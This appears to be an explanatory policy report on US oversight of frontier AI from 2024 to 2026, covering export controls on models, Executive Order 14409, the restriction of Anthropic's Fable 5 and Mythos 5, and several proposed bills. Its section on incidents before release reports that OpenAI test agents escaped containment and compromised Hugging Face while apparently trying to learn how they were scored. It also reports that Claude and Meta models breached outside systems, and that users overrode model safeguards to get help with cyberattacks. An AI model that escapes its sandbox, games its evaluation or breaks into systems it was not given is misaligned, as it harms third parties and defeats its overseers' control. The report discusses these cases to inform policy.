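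The bill's effect inside the United States would depend on its wording. A ban on remote access to certain chips, wherever they are, would cover a Chinese customer of a data centre in Virginia. A clause that only confirmed BIS's power over exports would not affect that customer. Neither version could make it a crime to have rented out chips in 2024, because the Constitution forbids Congress from punishing conduct that was legal at the time.

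At the end of November the proposal had not become law and was still one of several texts in circulation. If the final defence bill leaves it out, its supporters will have to start again in January, because unfinished bills, which would include the Remote Access Security Act, lapse when a Congress ends.

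## Review before release and proposed training permits, 2024 to 2026

The federal government has also used export controls on finished models. On 12 June 2026, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to keep foreigners from using two of its newest models, ten days after President Trump signed an order that disclaimed any mandatory licensing. Until then, federal officials had seen new models only when developers agreed to show them. Several bills in Congress would require review, and one would require it before training begins.

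### Testing by agreement

In August 2024 the Commerce Department's AI Safety Institute announced agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic. Both companies would give it access to major new models before and after release, so that its staff could test them and suggest improvements.

The first published results concerned an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The institute and its British counterpart tested the model's skills in biology, hacking and software development. They also tried to get past its safeguards with publicly known tricks, and mostly succeeded. Similar tricks worked on other companies' models. Anthropic still released the model that October, which shows the limits of an arrangement in which testers could report a weakness but the developer decided what to do about it.

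In December 2024 Senator Mitt Romney and four colleagues introduced a bill that would have required customer checks at data centres and cloud companies, and official review of certain very large models before release. It lapsed about two weeks later, when that Congress ended.

The Trump administration renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in 2025 and kept the voluntary testing. In May 2026, more companies, including Google and Microsoft, agreed to give the government access to their models for national-security purposes, according to the Washington Examiner's *Trump signs AI order creating voluntary system for early government access*.

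### Executive Order 14409

Trump had planned to sign a broader order on 21 May. *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats* (Mitchell, 2026) says he postponed it because he disliked "certain aspects", reportedly after calls from his former AI adviser David Sacks and other industry figures. The abandoned draft also described its review as voluntary. According to the Washington Times (2026), the main addition to the signed version was a clause that rules out reading the order as a licensing or clearance requirement.

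The order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), gave officials 60 days from 2 June to set up a procedure. They were to build a classified benchmark of how well models perform hacking and other cyber tasks. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) would decide which models scored highly enough to count as "covered frontier models", and a developer could ask about a model it was still developing. The developer of a covered model could give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners", whom the developer and the government would choose together. These might include companies that run critical infrastructure and need time to fix their software.

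The 30 days therefore come before the first release to selected outsiders, which may be well before the public launch. A test result triggers the review, so it could cover a small model with dangerous skills that a compute threshold would miss. But the benchmark covers only cyber skills, so a model that could help someone make a pathogen but was poor at hacking would not trigger the review.

Keeping the benchmark classified makes it harder for a developer to train a model to do well or badly on the test. It also makes it hard for outsiders to check that officials treat rival companies alike. The order lets officials share their assessments with developers "as appropriate", which leaves the choice to the officials.

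The disclaimer covers the development of models as well as their release, but it applies only to "this section" of the order. Nobody can use section 3 as authority for a licence, though officials keep their powers under other laws. Commerce used one of those powers ten days later.

### Eighteen days in June

Anthropic had been cautious with its Mythos models, which are unusually good at finding flaws in software. In April it gave an early version only to the government and a few dozen security vendors and large technology companies. In June it publicly released Fable 5, which is essentially Mythos 5 with added safeguards. According to HSF Kramer, Anthropic had shown the government the model beforehand and worked with officials to reduce the risks.

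Within days, reports emerged that users could override the safeguards and get help with cyberattacks. On 12 June Commerce used its export-control powers to order Anthropic to stop any foreign national from using Fable 5 or Mythos 5, and gave it 90 minutes to comply. Anthropic could not tell its American users from the rest, so it disabled the models for all users worldwide.

On 26 June the government let Anthropic offer Mythos 5 to a limited set of vetted users. It withdrew the controls on both models on 30 June, and Anthropic began to restore access. In the meantime the company had changed its privacy policy to say that it may collect users' citizenship and nationality. If it collects them, it could obey a similar order in future without cutting off all its users. That would disrupt Americans less and also make such an order easier to issue.

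HSF Kramer call this the first use of export controls to restrict foreign access to frontier models.

Anthropic negotiated instead of suing, but one of its customers, a legal-technology company called Legion with offices and staff in Canada, did sue. Legion claimed that losing the models had significantly harmed its business. The government withdrew the controls within a week of the first reports of the suit, which left little for a court order to achieve for Legion. Courts also have little room to review BIS's export decisions, and a customer is in a weaker position than an exporter because it may learn of an order only when the service stops.

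### Was it a licence?

HSF Kramer argues that the review is "not so voluntary", since a developer that declines to take part risks last-minute export controls. It also cites reports that the administration asked OpenAI to stagger the release of its GPT-5.6 model, beginning with a small group of approved organisations. OpenAI had strong reason to comply, since the request came about two weeks after the order to Anthropic. In October, *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) went further and called the arrangement a de facto licensing system.

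The administration responds that the framework is voluntary, that the order rules out mandatory licensing, and that the aim is to protect critical infrastructure without giving up America's lead in AI. Skadden's *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* (2026) likewise says the order imposes no licensing or preclearance requirement. One can also defend the June directive as an emergency response to a specific flaw. Officials lifted it after 18 days, which fits that explanation.

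The critics are right that Fable 5 and Mythos 5 were in effect subject to licensing. Between 12 and 30 June, Anthropic needed official permission to offer the models abroad, and on 26 June it got permission for a list of approved users. The GPT-5.6 episode is weaker evidence of licensing, because nobody has shown that officials threatened OpenAI. Neither episode created a general duty for other developers to wait for approval.

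The warning about refusing to take part needs qualifying, because Anthropic gave the government an early look at its models and Commerce still imposed a ban later. Cooperation may, as HSF Kramer suggest, have helped the company get its models back. Under a formal licensing system, Anthropic might at least have known what it had to show and how long officials had to decide.

The 60 days for designing the framework ended on 1 August, but the administration had still not published it on 13 October. Conner lists questions this left open, including which models the framework covers, who may see the framework, and whether a developer that takes part may also share its model with a foreign government, which matters to the British institute. The rules were voluntary, but a company outside the arrangement, such as a start-up about to finish its first frontier model, could not read them.

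The voluntary accord of 29 September commits the six companies to internal controls, outside audits and a board committee, according to the Associated Press. An auditor who found a serious problem could tell the company's board, but the accord gives no official the power to stop a release or a training run.

### Incidents before release

The June dispute concerned a model that the public could already use. A month later, a worse incident involved models that OpenAI was still testing.

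MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* reports that the models broke out of an isolated test environment, reached the internet and compromised Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. OpenAI later acknowledged that the models had also got into four other services. METR, a research group that tests AI models, found in its August investigation that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack. The agents seem to have been trying mainly to learn how the evaluation scored them.

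A review at release could not have prevented the breach, because OpenAI had not yet offered the system to anyone. The 30-day preview under Executive Order 14409 would also have come too late. The breach is good evidence that some oversight has to start earlier.

It is less clear that a training permit would have helped. The failure happened during an evaluation, which supporters of oversight want developers to carry out. An official reviewing OpenAI's plans beforehand would have read that the test environment was isolated, as OpenAI evidently believed. Someone would have had to inspect the environment itself to find the problem. The most direct remedy is a containment standard for testing very capable models, with inspections. A government could impose one without deciding who may train models.

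Anthropic's Claude models reached the internet from test environments run by third parties and got into the real systems of three organisations. Meta disclosed that one of its models had hacked another company after a configuration error gave it internet access. Each new evaluator adds another place where such an error can occur. If federal testers are to have frontier models for 30 days, their machines also have to meet the standard.

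In September 2026, OpenAI said that a safety case should come before a frontier reinforcement-learning run. A safety case is a structured, evidence-based argument that a system is safe enough for a particular setting. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks and the training program adjusts its parameters to make successful behaviour more likely. Developers usually do this after pre-training, and use it to teach models to carry out long tasks on their own.

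This is a notable concession from a developer that release is too late for the first serious check. It also suggests that review would be better timed just before reinforcement learning than at the start of training, because by then there is a model to test. A reviewer could examine how the model behaves and where it will run. A permit granted only at the start of training would miss this stage. The weakness is that OpenAI would write its own safety case, and without a law nobody outside the company could reject it.

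After the July breach, Representatives George Whitesides, a Democrat, and Pat Harrigan, a Republican, proposed a more modest measure, a bill to monitor how well frontier systems can do AI research on their own. *Rep. Whitesides Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Reduce the Risk of Superintelligent AI*, published by Whitesides' office, notes that a company's most advanced systems are not always the ones the public sees. Monitoring would let officials learn about those systems, which they could hardly regulate otherwise.

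### What the bills would do

Bullis (2026) reported in *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch* that members of Congress had introduced dozens of AI bills by mid-September. One is called the AI Kill Switch Act. The proposals most clearly relevant to training differ most in when an official would step in.

**The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act** is the strictest of these proposals. Sanders and Casar announced it on 3 September and introduced it on the 23rd. It would permanently ban the development and deployment of artificial superintelligence, and would pause the development of "advanced" AI until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had written safety rules. Landes reports in *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban* that the pause would apply at 10^25 training operations. Developers in the United States would therefore have to stop at the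 same threshold at which developers in Europe must notify the Commission.

Roll Call's *AI 'superintelligence' ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) explains why news reports disagree about the timing of the review. The department's rules would make companies submit plans before development and get final approval before public deployment. During the pause, training above the threshold would be illegal. After the pause, the plan requirement would work as a training permit if the department could reject plans, and otherwise only as a notice requirement. According to Wilkins, the head of the department would define "advanced" AI and could move the threshold.

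The sponsors had changed their definition of superintelligence by the time they introduced the bill. The early summary by Sanders and Casar, in *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, covered systems that match or exceed human performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or that someone could easily modify to do so. A prosecutor might have argued that some models already on the market met this definition. The press release at introduction, reprinted in the Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, refers instead to AI that exceeds human performance across most domains. Both versions also cover AI able to disempower humanity.

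The newer wording is an improvement, but the bill would also ban what it calls precursor characteristics. According to Roll Call, these include the capacity to deceive humans, modify the system's own functions, or help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. The ban on helping design weapons is fairly clear. But almost any fluent chatbot has some capacity to deceive, so the department would have to decide how much to allow, and that decision would determine whether much of the industry could operate.

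**The FRONTIER Act** (H.R. 9925) was introduced on 23 July and has three Republican and three Democratic sponsors, led by Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026). It followed a 269-page draft that the two had published in June. Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026) reports that, under the draft, developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue would publish a safety plan and hire licensed auditors to check every six months that they were following it. The auditors would have full access to records, staff and systems.

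The June draft would not require approval for a training run or a release. But a six-monthly audit could cover a model that the company used only internally, which a review at release would miss. According to Lau and colleagues, Trahan's planned changes to H.R. 9925 would strengthen this by adding audits and disclosures on the use of AI systems to build new models. The June draft's main federal duties and its freeze on state laws about how companies develop AI would have expired after three years.

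The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act (S. 2938), one of two other Senate proposals for reviewing finished models, was introduced by Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal in 2025. It would set up a testing programme in the Energy Department for systems trained with more than 10^26 operations. The tests would include attempts to defeat a model's safeguards by methods at least as strong as those used in practice. As Legisletter's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* explains, a developer that did not comply could not deploy its system. To comply, a developer would have to take part and hand over what the department asks for, but its system would not have to pass the tests. Under the text at Congress.wiki, officials would also draw up options for controlling superintelligence, including nationalisation, and send Congress a plan for permanent oversight within 360 days.

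In September 2026 Senate negotiators were working on a draft bill that would impose a duty of care on AI companies, override state AI laws and let officials block unsafe models (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). In an open letter that June, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called for regulation that could block the unsafe public deployment of powerful models. Days after the letter, the Commerce Department blocked one of Anthropic's models without such legislation.

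The table compares the order with the three schemes whose terms are clearest.

| | What triggers it | When the check happens | Who decides | Reach over data centres | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14409 | Score on a classified cyber benchmark | Up to 30 days before release to trusted partners | NSA director decides which models qualify; developer decides whether to take part | None | None |
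| June draft by Obernolte and Trahan | Revenue above $500 million and a frontier model | Audits every six months; disclosures before release | Licensed auditors, with CAISI overseeing | Auditors see the developer's own systems | Up to $1 million per violation per day |
| S. 2938 | More than 10^26 operations | Before deployment | Energy Department | No separate duty on data centres | At least $1 million a day |
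| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | More than 10^25 operations, adjustable | Pause first; then plans before development and approval before deployment | Department of Artificial Intelligence | Full access to developers' facilities, including data centres | Dissolution of the company; up to 20 years in prison; industry bans of 10 years |

Only the last would affect data centres on any significant scale. Sanders went further in a March 2026 bill, the U.S. Senate's *To impose a moratorium on the construction of new data centers* (2026), which would stop new construction until Congress passed an AI safety law. The bill would not restrict the chips that developers already have.

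The one-page summary of the superintelligence bill mentions neither a deadline for the department's decisions nor a route to court. If a statute creating a permit doesn't provide for court review, a refused applicant can normally sue under the Administrative Procedure Act, the general law on federal agencies, and a court can set aside an arbitrary decision. But such cases often take longer than the 90 days of a training run. Including a deadline and a route to court in the bill would give the permit a better chance of surviving a prior-restraint challenge.

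None of these bills was close to passing in December 2026. The superintelligence bill and its Senate companion, S. 5493, were still in committee and will lapse in early January unless Congress passes them first. Lau and colleagues put the incoming Democratic majorities at 259 seats to 173 or more in the House and at least 56 to 44 in the Senate. Fifty-six seats is short of the 60 votes that most bills need in the Senate, and both majorities are well short of the two-thirds of each chamber needed to override a veto.

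### For and against a permit to train

Supporters of a permit can point to theft, risky internal use and escapes from tests, which can all happen before release and cause some irreversible harm. Employees of leading developers have backed the Sanders and Casar bill, including an OpenAI safety researcher and a Google DeepMind engineer. The Los Angeles Times quotes the engineer as calling an existential catastrophe the "most likely outcome" of the present course. The sponsors also note that the companies had promised to stop if their technology advanced faster than their safeguards. *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, presents the bill as a way to replace such promises with a federal regulator's rules.

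Opponents can reply that most of these harms have narrower remedies. A security standard addresses theft, and a containment standard addresses escapes. Internal use is harder to address, because a company that uses a model to improve its successor may not be breaking any security rule. A check during training has an advantage over both standards and release reviews for internal use, provided that officials have something they can test.

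The June draft would have given CAISI $300 million over three years, or about $100 million a year. Renting the chips for a single run of 10^26 operations costs $138 million at $2 per chip-hour, so the agency could not repeat a developer's experiments. It wouldn't necessarily have to, since drug regulators mostly judge trials that the manufacturer pays for. But drug regulators have decades of experience with which trials predict harm in patients. Nobody has comparable experience with models that do not yet exist, so officials might not know what to look for. They could much more easily run a permit system based on inspecting security than one based on forecasting capabilities.

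Delay causes losses at any stage, but they fall on different people. If 32,000 rented H100s stand idle while an agency decides, they cost the developer or the chips' owner about $1.5 million a day. Applying early or using the chips to run finished models can reduce that loss. When Commerce stopped Fable 5 after release, the losses fell on customers such as Legion that had built their work around the model and had no warning. This is an underrated argument for checking earlier, but it holds only if the early check makes a later ban less likely, which the government's preview of Fable 5 did not do.

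Daniel Castro, president of the technology-policy think tank ITIF, called a ban on advances in AI a profound mistake, arguing that more capable systems could speed up medical research, raise productivity and lower costs for families (ITIF, 2026). Casar answers that the bill would not pause all AI, and he too hopes for medical breakthroughs. Narrow tools for biology might stay below the bill's threshold, but researchers also use general models that would exceed it.

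The threshold also affects competition. Large companies can afford lawyers and compliance departments, so a permit requirement may protect them from newcomers. This worry seems overstated at 10^26 operations, since anyone able to spend $138 million on chips can pay for an application. At 10^25, the chips would cost about $14 million, which many start-ups can raise. Requiring a permit there, with months of waiting, would hurt them far more than it would hurt Google. The department could raise or lower the threshold.

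Officials could also use the power for political ends. The president can dismiss a cabinet secretary at will, and in August a federal judge found that this administration had punished Anthropic for criticising it in public. A permit office would give officials leverage over every frontier developer before every large run. Supporters can reply that officials already have leverage, as the 90-minute order showed, and that a statute with published criteria, written reasons and a right to sue would leave them less room for favouritism. That reply is fair for a carefully written statute, but not for a bill that lets one official define which AI counts as "advanced".

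Foreign competition is the objection the White House cares about most. Trump told the United Nations in September that "whoever wins superintelligence wins". Casar acknowledged, according to Roll Call, that some in the industry reject a mandatory American pause without an international agreement. The bill would direct the government to seek such agreements and to use export controls in the meantime. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group that wants an enforceable deal with China, praised the sponsors but did not endorse the ban and asked for a more measured approach.

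Trump also said that the United States is leading China "by a lot". If so, a review of a few weeks would not end that lead. The pause is a bigger risk because it has no end date. It would last until Congress had funded a new department and the department had written its rules. The Commerce Department once took three years just to propose a rule on cloud customers.
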